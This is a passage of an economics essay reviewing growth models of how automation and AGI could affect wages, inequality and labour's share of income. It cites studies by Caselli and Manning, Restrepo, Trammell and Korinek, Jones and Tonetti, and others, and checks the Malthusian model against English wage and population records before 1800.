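3. All workers gain if they can move freely between occupations, because relative wages then stay fixed and all wages rise together.

The proof is short when there is only one type of worker and one type of good. Total wages equal output minus what firms pay for capital and materials. A new technology raises output before anyone changes the quantity of inputs. Because the price of materials and the return on capital are constant, none of this initial gain goes to their suppliers. Firms may then buy more machines, but each extra machine earns only what it costs. Competition removes any excess profit, so the whole initial gain goes to workers as higher wages.

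In the earlier example, a 1% rise in A lets the economy with 100 workers produce 1 extra unit before any new investment. After capital has adjusted, total wages rise from 60 to 61. In the Malthusian economy, the same improvement raises total rent from 40 to 41 after population has adjusted. Workers there are in the same position as machine owners in the industrial economy, because the wage always returns to subsistence, and landlords collect the whole gain.

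The result therefore depends on labour being the only input whose supply cannot expand at a constant price. The model assumes a constant interest rate, which means that savers will supply any amount of capital at the same return, and constant returns to scale, which mean that no fixed input has been left out. The proof does not depend on what the technology does or how many jobs it eliminates, so the result is unusually general. Evidence about AI's abilities could refute it only by showing that labour is no longer the fixed input.

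Caselli and Manning consider what would happen if robots required some rare earth that nobody could produce in larger quantities. The owners of the rare earth might then collect the gains. But workers can still gain when a second input is fixed, because labour is still an input that producers cannot multiply. In the Cobb-Douglas case, if labour receives 50% of output, capital 30% and land 20%, and both labour and land are fixed, doubling A multiplies both the wage and the rent by 2.7.

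Wages could also fall if new technology raised the interest rate, allowed firms to charge higher markups over cost, or made investment goods more expensive relative to consumer goods. For example, an invention might make machines much more useful for producing consumer goods but no easier to build. If only a limited group of workers can build them, the price of machines rises. The machines' builders and owners earn more, while the average wage may fall. Caselli and Manning cite data showing that investment goods have instead become cheaper relative to consumer goods. In the abstract of the published version (2019), they state the second result a little more cautiously, describing a fall in all workers' wages as unlikely.

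Some workers can still lose out, because the average wage can rise while demand for their occupations disappears. Comparing economies only after they have fully adjusted also leaves out the years of adjustment, which may last for much of a worker's career.

Caselli and Manning note that their result does not cover the case where producers can build robots identical to people. Labour would then no longer be a fixed input, and economists would need a different model.

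### Why scarce labour attracts invention

These models take the direction of technology as given, but inventors choose what to work on. John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. A machine that costs £50 a year and saves ten weeks of work is worth buying if the weekly wage is £6, but not if it is £3.

Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, reviews historical arguments of this kind. The historian H. J. Habakkuk claimed in 1962 that American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because of "the dearness and inelasticity of American, compared with British, labour". Inelasticity here means that higher wages did not quickly produce more workers. Robert Allen has made a similar case about the Industrial Revolution. The spinning jenny, the water frame and the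 carding machine spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and much more slowly in France and India, where the machines saved less money. These comparisons fit the theory, though the countries differed in many ways besides the cost of labour.

Scarce labour makes it more profitable to replace each worker, but it also leaves fewer people to use a new machine, and high wages reduce the profits of the firms that might buy it. Acemoglu shows that scarce labour encourages technological progress if new technology lowers the marginal product of labour, and discourages progress if new technology raises it. Most standard growth models assume that technology raises it, so in those models a shortage of workers slows progress.

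Technology has raised wages over the past two centuries, and Acemoglu argues that this is compatible with Habakkuk's claim, though the two seem to conflict. Each new machine may reduce the value of an extra worker to the firm that installs it, while the accumulated effect of past inventions keeps wages rising.

Scarcity has a clearer effect on the kind of technology that gets invented. *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2000) models firms that can invent either products made with labour or products made with capital. The reward for inventing the first kind is proportional to total wages, and the reward for the second is proportional to the total income of capital. If capital's share becomes unusually large, firms turn to technology that makes capital more effective.

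Making machines more effective brings capital's share back down when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the effectiveness of every machine reduces capital's share from 40% to 25% before investment responds, because effective capital is now more plentiful relative to labour. Profit-seeking innovation therefore keeps both shares roughly stable. Saving already adds machines every year, so in the long run only the effectiveness of labour needs to keep improving. The model's explanation, which Uzawa's theorem lacks, relies on saving being unable to increase the supply of labour.

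The direction of invention also depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If the elasticity is 2, making machines twice as effective raises capital's share of income from 40% to 49%. This increases the reward for inventions that make machines more effective still, so the incentive that used to stabilise the labour share would now push it down. A forecast that raises the elasticity above one but leaves the direction of technology unchanged will therefore understate how far the labour share could fall.

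High wages could bring about that change. Trammell and Korinek argue that if people can build machines that do all human work at any finite cost, rising wages will eventually make it profitable to do so. Suppose such a machine cost $500,000 a year to run and never got cheaper. A worker who earns $60,000 today, with pay rising by 2% a year, would become more expensive than the machine after about 107 years.

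## What growth models predict when machines can do people's work

The simplest model of full automation adds what machines produce to what people produce:

Y = AK + BL

In this formula, K is the number of machines, L is the number of hours people work, A is the yearly output of one machine, and B is the output of an hour of human work. Machines and people are perfect substitutes, so an extra hour of work adds B to output however many machines there are. In a competitive market, the wage is therefore B.

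Suppose people produce 60 units and machines 40. The number of workers stays the same while the stock of machines doubles five times:

| Doublings of the machine stock | Output from machines | Output from people | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 43% |
| 2 | 160 | 60 | 27% |
| 3 | 320 | 60 | 16% |
| 4 | 640 | 60 | 9% |
| 5 | 1,280 | 60 | 4.5% |

Total wages are 60 in every row. Output per human hour rises more than thirteenfold while the wage stays the same, so pay no longer rises with productivity. Nobody earns less than before, and the labour share falls only because the rest of the economy grows.

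Saving can fund this growth because the return on machines no longer falls as they multiply. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. The stock keeps growing if the saving rate times A exceeds the fraction of machines that wears out each year. In an economy that saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its machines each year, if A is 0.1, saving only replaces the worn-out machines and growth never starts. If A is 0.4, growth settles at 3% a year and the five doublings take about 67 years. If A is 1, growth settles at 15% a year and the doublings take about 17 years. Capital alone can therefore sustain growth only if machines are cheap relative to what they produce. If A also rises over time, growth keeps accelerating.

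### Separate thresholds for wages and the labour share

Perfect substitution is the limiting case in which the elasticity of substitution is infinite. When the elasticity is finite but above one, adding machines raises the wage but lowers labour's share of income. In Solow's example with an elasticity of 2, the wage doubled while labour's share halved.

Trammell and Korinek show that when capital and labour are the only inputs and returns to scale are constant, more capital can never lower the wage. Payments to machines and workers add up to total output, and an extra machine earns what it adds to output. If it also reduces what the other machines earn, the lost income goes to workers, the only other recipients. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the other machines' earnings don't fall, so the wage stays the same.

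A third input that cannot expand changes this result, because its owners can collect the income instead. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* derives its wage threshold by adding AI capital while holding ordinary physical capital constant, although firms in the full model accumulate both. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, the fixed input is land. In both cases, more machines lower the wage only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour exceeds one divided by the fixed input's share of income.

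| Input that does not expand | Its share of income | Labour share falls if the elasticity exceeds | Wage falls if the elasticity exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | Never falls |
| Land, at most its share today | 5% | 1 | 20 |
| Physical capital, in the short run | 33% | 1 | 3 |
| Land, in a farming economy | 40% | 1 | 2.5 |

If land receives 5% of income, the labour share falls and the wage rises at any elasticity of substitution between machines and labour from 1 to 20. Published estimates for ordinary capital are far below 20, but they are for machines that do parts of jobs. A machine that could do everything a person does would be close to a perfect substitute, so those estimates are little help in judging whether the elasticity for AGI would be above or below 20.

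Wages can also fall without any fixed input if new technology draws capital away from workers. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with two sectors, one that uses only robots and one in which people work with equipment. When robots become more productive, investors move money out of equipment and into robots until both earn the same return. Workers then have less equipment and produce less, so their wages fall.

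If equipment receives 40% of income in the sector that employs people, and both sectors are already operating, doubling the output of each robot reduces equipment per worker by about two thirds and the wage by 37%. To keep the wage from falling, human work would have to become 59% more effective. Its effectiveness has to grow at least two thirds as fast as that of robots. Caselli and Manning's result that the average wage must rise does not apply here, because it assumes a constant interest rate, whereas here better robots raise the return on all capital.

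### What it costs to replace a worker

These models take the productivity of machines and people as given. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives the wage from a more basic quantity, the computing power needed to replicate a person's work. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of work, including physical work through robots, with a finite amount of computing power, and that the available computing power keeps growing.

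Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as energy production, logistics and infrastructure upkeep, must expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as the arts, hospitality and customer support, can stay at its present scale without holding back growth. In his model, machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, and an hour of human labour is worth the computing power it saves.

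Suppose a unit of computing power yields $1 of output. Replicating an hour of a paralegal's document work takes 2 units, and replicating an hour with anxious clients takes 15. The paralegal should spend the day with clients and will earn $15 an hour. Building more data centres does not reduce this wage, since each unit of computing power still yields $1. Nor does software that halves the computing power every task needs, since the client work then takes 7.5 units but each unit yields $2. The wage falls only if software improves faster at client work than at other tasks.

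Supplementary work does not lead to rising wages either. People may continue to do some of it without machines, but only because they do it for less than the computing power would cost. If their pay rose above that cost, employers would switch to machines.

The labour share therefore tends to zero while wages level off. In Restrepo's formula, the labour share cannot exceed the fraction of the economy's total computing power that human brains supply. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, assuming that software is as efficient as the brain and that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second. This capacity has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. Matching all 8 billion people would take just under ten more doublings, or about eight years at that rate, and would cap the labour share at half. Restrepo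 also cites estimates of the brain's speed as high as 10^18 operations per second, which would add ten doublings and another eight years. Both timelines leave out the robots that physical work requires.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. If some workers withdrew to a zone without AI and produced exactly what they used to, they would earn their old wages. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which cannot happen in a competitive economy that already uses its workers efficiently.

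The proof holds only if human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If workers also needed land or equipment, they would have to outbid the AGI economy for it, and the zone could not reproduce the old wages. In Trammell and Korinek's model, robots lower wages in this way, by making equipment more expensive to finance. Restrepo acknowledges the exception but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy as well.

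Some people can lose a great deal even if total wages rise. When computing power limits automation, machines take over tasks gradually and wages change smoothly, but when software is the limit, a single advance can automate a task suddenly. Workers whose last remaining task is automated suddenly are certain to take a pay cut, because they lose the premium they earned as the only people who could do it.

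### A fixed input and wages below subsistence

Suppose machine labour multiplies the effective workforce by 1,000, buildings and equipment expand in step, and the technology level stays the same. The wage then falls by about 29% if land receives 5% of income, and by about 94% if land receives 40%, as in the Malthusian example. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of one between land and the other inputs, so the wage is multiplied by 1,000 raised to the power of minus land's share.

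Better technology could make up for the loss. If land's share of income is 5%, the technology level would have to rise by 41%, which takes 17 years at 2% growth a year. If the share is 40%, it would have to rise sixteenfold, which takes about 140 years at the same rate.

Faster growth is not enough to raise wages. In Trammell and Korinek's model where land receives 5% of income, technology that improves by 1% a year supports output growth of 20% a year once machines are perfect substitutes for people. The wage still stays flat in the long run, because it moves in proportion to the return on machines, and investors keep adding machines until that return falls to the minimum savers accept.

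In an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argues that AGI could push human wages below subsistence. He puts the chance at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He defines subsistence as the bare minimum needed to stay alive, which is often less than the subsistence wage in a Malthusian model.

He argues that in the short run, AI workers may multiply much faster than railways, factories and other physical capital, which would then act as the fixed input. Rapid innovation could offset the downward pressure on wages for many years. But technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would raise productivity by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the long run, when innovation slows, land and energy become the constraints, and more machine labour lowers the wage. Wages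 would not stop falling at the Malthusian floor, because machines can keep multiplying after human wages drop below the cost of food.

How plausible this is depends heavily on the fixed input. Take a worker who earns $60,000 a year and could survive on $2,000, so that the wage has to fall by about 97%:

| Fixed input | Multiplication of labour needed for a 97% fall |
|---|---|
| 5% of income, elasticity of one | More than 10^29 times |
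| 40% of income, elasticity of one | About 5,000 times |
| 5% of income at first, elasticity of 0.5 | About 90 times |

The argument fails for any realistic number of machines if the elasticity is one and land keeps its current share. It becomes much stronger if physical capital cannot keep up, or if producers cannot easily replace the fixed input. Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will be such a hard constraint in the foreseeable future. Sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use energy, and the metals used in electronics are widespread in the crust, though at low concentrations.

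Wages would fall further measured in food than in goods overall, because machine owners would bid up the price of land. If land makes up 20% of the cost of food, a thousandfold increase in labour reduces the food an hour's wage can buy by 75%, while the wage measured in all goods falls by 29%.

Investors stop building machines that do not pay for themselves, so with perfect substitution the wage also cannot stay below the cost of owning and running a machine that does the same work. Barnett's prediction can hold in the long run only if this cost is lower than the cost of keeping a person alive. He argues that it will be, because AI systems do not get tired or distracted and so should produce more per unit of energy. That is plausible for the distant future, but his estimate of a one-in-three chance within 20 years is a judgement that does not follow from the model. He adds that people could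 still live well on dividends, government support or charity.

### Can the labour share reach zero?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth becomes more concentrated over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think this was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, as the rich accumulated capital, the workers needed to use it became relatively scarce. The return on capital fell and wages rose, which limited the effect on inequality. Robots that could replace those workers would remove this limit. Capital's share of income would then approach 100%, and incomes would become as unequal as the ownership of capital.

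Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, importing machines that make their underused workers more productive.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. He accepts that AI may make it easy to replace workers. But for labour's share to vanish, he argues, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, or capital must grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if every additional machine earns more than the return savers demand plus the value the machine loses each year. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value annually,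 mostly because better hardware replaces it. If savers demand another 3%, new machines must earn more than 33% a year, forever. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

These two conditions are less separate than Albrecht suggests when he writes that perfect substitution makes labour worthless however much capital there is. In the equation Y = AK + BL, where machines substitute perfectly for labour, the wage never falls below B. Labour's share is 60% before the machines multiply, and it approaches zero only if they keep multiplying. The important question in both cases is therefore whether accumulation stops.

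Limited land can stop machines from accumulating, but perhaps not before labour's share of income has fallen almost to zero. Suppose machines are perfect substitutes for people, land receives 5% of income and technology is constant. If machines initially earn 1.1 times the hurdle rate, the combined quantity of human and machine labour grows 6.7 times before the return falls to that rate, and labour's share settles at about 8%. If they initially earn twice the hurdle rate, the combined quantity grows a millionfold, and labour's share falls below one ten-thousandth of 1%.

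Obsolescence is a weaker barrier than the 33% figure implies, because the progress that makes old machines obsolete also makes new ones cheaper. A machine that costs $100 and adds $20 of output a year returns 20% a year, less than the 33% required. If the price of an equivalent machine falls by 25% a year, it costs $56 after two years and needs to add only about $19 of output a year. Investors would then buy it, provided that it still adds $20.

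Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht objects that savers would invest less until their after-tax return recovered, leaving workers with fewer machines and lower wages. This is a good objection as long as machines raise wages. It does not apply under perfect substitution, where the wage is B with or without the extra machines. Where land is scarce, fewer machines would even raise wages.

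### Comparative advantage and bottleneck tasks

Comparative advantage can keep people in work, but it does not guarantee any particular wage. An Econlib article bases the argument for comparative advantage on people being limited by time and AI by computing power. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argues that people could have plentiful, well-paid jobs however good AI becomes, not that they certainly will. In Restrepo's model, pay in those jobs can never exceed the cost of the computing power the workers save.

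Restrepo explains why complete specialisation between AI and people, with some essential work left to people, would not last. Suppose machines build the frames of houses and people install the wiring. As machines multiply, frames pile up with nobody to wire them, and wiring becomes very expensive. Machine owners can then profit by moving some machines to wiring, even if machines are comparatively bad at it. The price of wiring falls to the cost of having a machine do it, and electricians' pay falls with it.

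The outcome reverses if machines cannot do the wiring at any price. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) models this possibility. It treats tasks as links in a chain and sets the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.3, so unlimited output from some tasks cannot make up for a shortage in others. As Jones says elsewhere, computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

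This limits the gains from even extreme progress. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If machines became infinitely productive at everything software does now, GDP would rise by less than 2%. Jones and Tonetti then take a third of GDP as a rough measure of cognitive work. If machines became infinitely productive at that too, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. But this result depends heavily on the elasticity. GDP would rise by 50% if the elasticity were 0.5, and would more than triple if it were 0.75.

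Labour's share of income depends on what happens to the last few tasks that people do. If people must always do 5% of tasks, measured by their share of costs, infinite automation of the rest multiplies output by about 3.6. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Machines become so abundant that capital's share of income falls to zero and labour's rises to 100%. If machines can eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100% and growth explodes. If the set of human tasks keeps shrinking but never disappears, capital's share settles at around 36%.

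In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two calibrations, these three futures look almost the same for 75 years, so we could not tell from a steady labour share now which one is coming. Their history of automation shows why the range of automated tasks matters. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks in US private business had stayed as it was in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of the growth in its technology level since then, even though machines kept improving. The direction of this result is more convincing than its size, because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, and the estimate ranges from 57% to 134% under other elasticities.

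Jones and Tonetti disagree with Restrepo more about what machines will be able to do than about economics. Restrepo assumes that AGI can do all work with a finite amount of computing power, which rules out permanent human bottlenecks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops that assumption and finds that human labour persists if machines can never do some essential physical task. It can also persist if computing power stops growing while some tasks still take a lot of it to automate.

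It is hard to name a task that fits the first condition. Jones and Tonetti suggest calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten, but they expect people to keep such work for at least several decades, not necessarily forever. New tasks may not help for long either. Trammell and Korinek point out that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that could replicate all of them could also do any new job.

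### Goods that need a person

Some demand for human workers could survive even if machines can do the same work. People might still pay to hear a human singer, for example, even if a robot could sing as well. Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on goods and services whose value depends partly on who provides them. He counts teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and the arts among these.

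Imas's main evidence is how spending changes as people get richer. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and less than 2% do now. He cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain more than 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices explain the rest. The richest fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

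Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% to one made with AI. This suggests that buyers care about human origin, at least when they want something exclusive. The experiment cannot show how much of their income they would spend on exclusive things made by people. Imas notes that the sectors he has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans, but many of those people have their jobs because no machine can yet do the work, not because customers insist on a person.

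Philip Trammell gives a simple example of how human-intrinsic goods could keep labour's share high in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A person's satisfaction, u, depends on machine-made goods K and human-made goods L:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most one. People can live happily without any human-made goods. Yet if K keeps growing while L stays fixed, labour's share of spending approaches 100%. With L equal to 1, the shares are:

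| Machine-made goods, K | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 8 | 93% |

A good's price reflects the value of one more unit of it. Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, each doubling of supply cuts the value of another unit by more than half, so total spending on those goods falls. Human-made goods keep their value because their supply does not grow. Standard growth models tend to leave out this possibility because they combine all goods into a single kind of output and assume that rich and poor people divide their spending the same way.

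Trammell and Korinek describe a case between the two extremes. Machines build more machines without human help, but consumer goods require both machines and people, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one. If capital grows by 15% a year and receives 40% of the income from consumer goods, consumption grows by 6% a year and workers receive the other 60% of that income. Growth can therefore be rapid while the labour share stays stable, but only if the elasticity stays at exactly one.

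Despite his own example, Trammell thinks labour's share will probably approach zero. One reason is that other things will stay scarce too, including beaches, historical artefacts and raw materials. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. People may also never get enough of some things that machines can provide, such as extra years of life. Armies, lawyers and advertisers compete with rivals, so they may want more machines because the other side has more. People who want status can own more capital than their neighbours instead of employing staff.

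Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. Someone who attends a concert gives up whatever else they could have done that evening. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, many people might skip the concert even if it were free. Trammell similarly argues that passengers who prefer a driverless car will not choose a human driver just because the ride is free.

Trammell's most important objection is that technology keeps producing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singing still accounts for almost none of GDP. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola fell from more than half of US soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, as companies developed other drinks. Trammell also cites Joachim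 Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, yet the US labour share has fallen because new technology created more uses for capital.

Imas and Trammell disagreed about this evidence in the comments on Imas's essay. Imas had pointed to billionaires, who spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and personal service. Trammell replied that the spending of today's rich shows what people would buy with more money, but not what they would buy after centuries of new inventions. His point is strong because the rich already favoured such services in the Middle Ages, and average incomes have since grown enormously without most people becoming performers or servants.

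However, the history does not settle the matter, because people still had to design, build and sell the cars and smartphones that drew spending away from singers. The labour share could therefore stay high without any special demand for the human touch. Imas makes a narrower claim than Trammell's example would allow, which is that labour's share may shrink but will remain substantial. Even then, most workers might not earn a good living, since a few famous performers could collect much of the income.

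## Records of wages, rents and population before 1800

If the Malthusian model is right about the world before 1800, better technology should have increased the population and left wages roughly unchanged. Historians can check this in some detail for England, where wage records go back to the thirteenth century, and much more roughly for other countries.

Population grew slowly before 1800. *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* calculates that between 130,000 BC and 1800 an average of 2.005 children per woman survived to adulthood, although women can bear 12 or more. England's population rose from 5.8 million around 1300 to 8.7 million around 1800, which implies 2.049 survivors per woman. Something kept the number of surviving children close to replacement level, but these figures alone cannot show that it was low wages, because disease, war and late marriage could have had the same effect.

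### Countries with better land and older farming

Ashraf and Galor tested the model by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. A dense population may itself produce more inventions, so they needed differences in technology that population had not caused. They used the number of years since most people within a country's present borders took up settled farming. Early farming societies could feed people who did not grow food, and some of those people developed writing, metalworking and states, which gave the early starters a lasting lead. Ashraf and Galor measured land quality by combining the share of land that is arable with an index of soil and temperature.

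An early start in farming might still reflect some hidden advantage that also raised population later. To address this, the researchers used the number of wild plant and animal species that prehistoric people could domesticate in each region, which influenced when farming began there. By the year 1, crops and livestock had spread far beyond their places of origin, so the wild species should have had no effect on population except through the timing of farming.

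The table gives the percentage difference in density or income that goes with a 1% difference in farming history or land quality, after allowing for latitude, access to water and continent.

| Year and source of advantage | Population density, all countries | Population density, countries with income data | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500, years of farming | 1.09 | 1.34 | 0.16 |
| 1500, land quality | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
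| 1000, years of farming | 1.48 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 1000, land quality | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1, years of farming | 1.93 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| 1, land quality | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

All the population density estimates are statistically significant, but none of the income estimates are. When Ashraf and Galor use only the differences in when farming began that wild species explain, the estimated effect of farming history on density in 1500 rises to 2.08.

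The density result is much stronger than the income result. It covers 128 to 147 countries, depending on the year, while the income result covers only 26 to 31. That is too few for the test with wild species, which is the best safeguard against hidden causes. The income estimates are also imprecise. In 1500, a country that had farmed for twice as long as another had about 2.5 times the density and 12% more income, but the margin of error on income runs from roughly 8% less to 36% more. Weighting countries by population raises the central income estimate to 21%. The data therefore show that technology raised population far more than income, but not that its effect on income was zero.

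The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. They are not firm measurements, and economists have suspected them of opposite biases. Several countries share exactly the same number, so Ashraf and Galor considered whether Maddison had filled gaps by assuming that living standards were similar everywhere, which would have built the Malthusian result into the data. They found enough variation between countries to doubt this, and giving less weight to repeated figures changed their results little. *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* makes the opposite complaint, that Maddison assumed better technology must have made people richer. His estimates for Western Europe rise from $450 a head in the year 1 to $1,232 in 1820.

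### English wages and the start of technological progress

*The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (Clark, 2005) reports no trend in the real wages of English building workers before 1800. Technology may have stood still, or it may have improved while a growing population absorbed the gain. Population figures help to separate these explanations, because a larger population at the same wage probably means that technology has improved. Clark uses this evidence to date the end of technological stagnation to around 1640. His farm-wage series in *The long march of history* (Clark, 2006) suggests that agricultural workers were already highly productive in the Middle Ages.

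The improvement after 1640 barely raised wages at first. According to *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, population growth absorbed all the technological progress of the later eighteenth century. Real wages did not rise between 1770 and 1817, and sustained gains began only in the 1820s.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, turned this comparison of wages and population into a statistical model. Their starting point is a wage equation of the same form as the one in the Malthusian example:

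w = constant × A / L^α

Here w is the real wage, A the technology level and L the amount of labour, which they first take to be proportional to population. The exponent α measures how steeply the wage falls as labour becomes more plentiful. They estimate it at 0.70 from the changes in wages and population between 1340 and 1360, a period that includes the Black Death. With that value, doubling the population lowers the wage by 38%. Once they know α, they attribute any change in the wage that population cannot explain to technology.

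England had almost exactly the same population and real wages in 1630 as in 1300, although both had changed a lot in between. The model therefore shows no technological progress before about 1600. In the version that includes capital, the technology level then grows by 2% a decade until 1800, which adds up to just under half over two centuries, and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

The date of the break is more secure than the estimated rate of technological progress. Bouscasse and colleagues date it to around 1600 using several wage series and other population figures, whether or not they allow for changes in the length of the working year. But their estimates of technological progress include the effects of anything else that raised wages at a given population, such as foreign trade and better institutions. They also assume that employers paid workers their marginal product, so workers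 gradually escaping from feudal obligations would look like slow technological progress.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the level of English technology was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. A series that Clark published in 2010 and later revised implies that it was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Part of the gap comes from an error in the 2010 series that produced a false drop of about a fifth between 1540 and 1550. The rest comes from differences in method and in estimates of what land, labour and capital earned.

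Evidence on rents is thinner. The model's rent data begin only in 1760, so earlier rents are inferred from wages and population. The model implies that rents were fairly stable before 1600 and grew afterwards, as one would expect if landowners collected part of the gain from better technology. After 1760 rents rose modestly while labour and capital grew very fast. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that land was becoming less important to production.

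Between 1730 and 1800, real wages in England fell slightly even though technology was improving. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for taking the gains, and economists now cite the episode as a possible precedent for AI. Bouscasse and colleagues instead argue that rapid population growth held wages down. If they are right, the episode is mainly evidence about how plentiful workers affect wages, and only weak evidence about the effect of machines that replace workers.

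### How strongly population held wages down

The Malthusian mechanism returns wages to subsistence only if population grows faster when people become better off. In England this response was weak. Real wages rose 161% between 1270 and 1440, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that this added only about 3% a decade to population growth, with a margin of error that includes no response. When they allow for changes in the number of days people worked, the response is clearer but still small, and a doubling of income adds about 6 percentage points a decade to population growth.

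These estimates imply that half of a population loss takes 354 years to disappear in the main version of the model and 116 years in the version with a changing working year. Earlier studies of England found half-lives of 107 years (Lee and Anderson) and 431 years (Crafts and Mills).

Because population responds so slowly, better technology can raise wages for a long time. Suppose population is initially stable and technology starts to improve by 3% a decade. Under the estimates that allow the working year to change, the wage rises by about 60% over the next 200 years, roughly half the 120% rise that would have occurred with a fixed population. The wage eventually settles at about twice its original level for as long as technology keeps improving. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that this could account for prosperous periods such as Song China and the Dutch golden age, which critics have cited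 against the Malthusian model.

In a column for VoxEU, Madsen, Robertson and Ye report a much stronger response, based on income and population data they assembled for 17 European countries between 900 and 1870. They estimate that incomes closed 2% to 3% of the gap to their long-run level each year, which would halve the gap in about 23 to 35 years. At that pace, a technological gain would raise wages for a generation or two at most.

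Errors in the data could explain part of the disagreement. If a historical record puts income too high in one period, a more accurate figure for the next will look like a fall back to normal, and the measured speed of convergence will be too high. English population history partly supports each side. Population had halved by 1450 and recovered by about 1600. A half-life of 116 years would close only 59% of the gap in that time, so other causes, such as fewer deaths from plague, would have to explain the rest. But population failed to recover during the century before 1450, when wages were rising, which is hard to reconcile with a half-life of 30 years unless repeated epidemics were responsible.

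Ashraf and Galor's findings are compatible with either speed. The countries they studied had been farming for nearly 5,000 years on average, which left a very long time for adjustment to differences in that history. Even with a half-life of 354 years, only 14% of a gap remains after a millennium. Their evidence supports the model's long-run prediction but does not show how long a particular generation would have kept its gains.

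### Day wages and annual earnings

Most long wage series record daily wages. To estimate annual income, historians have usually multiplied these by 250 days, whatever the century. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, argue that the working year varied far too much for this to be reliable. Scattered records suggest that people worked about 165 days a year at times in the Middle Ages and 330 during the Industrial Revolution. If those figures are right, the usual method overstates medieval incomes by about half and understates industrial ones by about a quarter.

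Humphries and Weisdorf collected 6,800 payments to English men hired by the year between 1260 and 1850. In their series, real annual income starts a long rise around 1600, about two centuries before the traditional date. They also divide annual pay by the day wage to find how many days a casual labourer would have had to work to earn the same amount. That number rises from fewer than 150 days in the medieval period to well over 300 during industrialisation.

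This calculation assumes that casual and annual workers earned about the same over a year. Humphries and Weisdorf found the same main trends when they instead assumed that casual workers earned a premium, which started at 5%, jumped to 25% when the plague struck and fell gradually back to 5% by about 1700.

Payment in kind is a bigger problem. Annual workers usually received board and lodging, and the accounts seldom give its value. Humphries and Weisdorf value it at the cost of a fixed basket of food, clothing, fuel and rent, and then measure total income in the same baskets. Real income is then one basket plus whatever the cash wage could buy. Before the plague, cash made up less than a fifth of pay, so more than four fifths of estimated income comes from this assumption. They compared their figures with surviving valuations of grain and board and found a fairly good match, except in the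 1560s and 1570s, when a poorer basket fitted better. Using a poorer basket in hard times makes the later rise in income steeper. The upward trend looks sound, but the early levels are uncertain.

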